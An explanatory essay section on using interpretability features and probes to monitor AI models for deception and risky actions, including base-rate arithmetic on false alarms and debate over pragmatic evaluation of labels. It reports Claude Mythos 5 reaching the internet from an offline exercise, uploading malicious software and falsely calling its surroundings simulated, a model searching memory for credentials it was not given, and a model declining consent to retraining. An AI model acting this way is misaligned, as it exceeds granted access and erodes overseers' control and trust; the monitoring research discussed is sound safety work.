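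By June 2026, Anthropic mainly used probes to flag transcripts and a verbalizer to investigate them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 cautions that a verbalizer's description indicates only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. In one simulated conversation about retraining, the model declined to consent but said it would not sabotage anything, while the verbalizer produced phrases about "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warned against reading these phrases as the model's own stance, because the conversation's focus on the model's autonomy could have prompted such associations by itself.

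Interpretability played an even smaller role in a later investigation. During a cybersecurity exercise that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet and uploaded malicious software to a public repository. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic investigated whether this claim was an honest mistake, a lie or something else. Interpretability tools provided weak evidence that some statements were more confident than the model's internal state, but Anthropic put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions.

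Experiments on the transcript were more informative. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of output in isolation, they judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Adding signs of a real system at one point in the transcript made the model say more often that the target might be real (in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%), but did not significantly change its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way, and found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The label "deception" might therefore have been wrong, even though the model's statements were false and convenient for its task.

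### False alarms

Suppose, as an invented example, that an auditor has 10,000 transcripts and the model is deceptive in 50 of them. A "deception" feature is active in 80% of the deceptive transcripts and in 2% of the rest. It raises 40 correct alarms and 199 false ones (2% of 9,950), and misses ten deceptive transcripts. The share of alarms that are correct is

40 / (40 + 199) = 40 / 239 ≈ 0.17

About five alarms in six are false, although the feature is 40 times as likely to be active in a deceptive transcript as in an honest one. In a test on 50 deceptive and 50 honest transcripts, the same feature would have raised 40 correct alarms and one false one, so 98% of its alarms would have been right. A test with equal numbers is therefore a poor guide to how a feature will perform when deception is rare.

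The number of false alarms also depends on what the label means. If all 199 came from stories about swindlers, "deception in the text" would be an accurate label for every alarm. They would be false alarms only if the label meant that the model was deceiving.

To monitor Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and cheating, and flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. In 10,000 transcripts similar to that set, a deception feature would flag about 100. If only 50 of the 10,000 were deceptive, at most half of the flags could be correct.

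Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. After further filtering, people reviewed the most concerning groups. This is a sensible way to find bad behaviour, and the reviewers did find some. But the published examples had passed several filters designed to keep concerning cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a feature's label is right when the feature is active.

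### Judging labels by a task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has argued since 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers judge their methods by success at a stated task. On this view, a "deception" label is good if it helps an auditor catch more deceptive transcripts, or catch them with less work, than the best simple alternative. The auditor does not have to settle first whether the model really has the concept of deception. Anthropic took a similar attitude in February 2026, when it described SAE features and related methods in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card as "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

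This approach makes the purpose explicit and failure measurable, if someone knows the right answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues met this condition by using a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents had to find the root cause of the misbehavior, and those given descriptions of the model's activations succeeded more often than agents with other tools. For an ordinary model, nobody has a complete list of deceptions to score a label against.

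The most accurate predictor may have no readable labels. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), who work at the bank Barclays, built a monitor for AI agents that use external tools, such as programs that look up market data or send messages to clients. Before each action, the monitor uses the model's activations to estimate whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the action is. A probe trained directly on the activations predicted better than one trained on SAE features, but Tatsat and Shater kept the features because staff who investigate an alarm can inspect them.

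Templeton and colleagues found that features had an advantage when examples were scarce. They computed directions from the same few prompts they had used to find their features, but they could not interpret these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. Which method works better may therefore depend on whether there are enough examples to train a good probe.

The monitor's risk levels also reflect the needs of its users. Tatsat and Shater used groups of keywords to classify reading data as low risk, and logging in or sending messages outside the organisation as high risk. A news agency, which sends messages outside all day, might reasonably classify those messages differently. Tatsat and Shater also tested which features mattered by setting some to zero and running the probe again. As they point out, this shows what the monitor relies on, not what causes the agent to choose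 a tool. An engineer who suppressed those features to prevent risky actions would be using the labels for a purpose the experiment did not test.

The main objection to the pragmatic approach is that a label can succeed at one task and mislead in another. In one session, for example, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. The label was useful for detection, but someone who took it to mean that the feature causes unsafe behaviour would expect raising the feature to make the model continue the search more often.

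Anthropic found instead that raising the feature strongly suppressed the search, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Lowering the feature also reduced the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more likely and a larger one made it less likely. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and its bad connotations, so a strong activation can trigger a refusal. In Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, raising a feature for unsafe code to five times its highest observed value made the model write code with a memory error. Two features with nearly the same label can therefore have opposite effects in different models and settings.

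Even when a label works for its stated task, the result needs a control. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.5 behaved well only because it suspected a test, so the company suppressed features and other directions associated with that suspicion. Bad behaviour increased modestly in Anthropic's automated audits. Suppressing random features had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the increase came from disturbing the model, regardless of the labels. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, some of the chosen directions caused a slight increase and the random ones did not, which is better evidence that the labels mattered.

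A pragmatist can answer the objection by including the task in the label, as in "flags risky code; do not use for steering", and retesting the label before it is used for another task. The label would also have to include the model version. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of Claude Mythos Preview's training, so a label that passed its test on one version could fail on the next.
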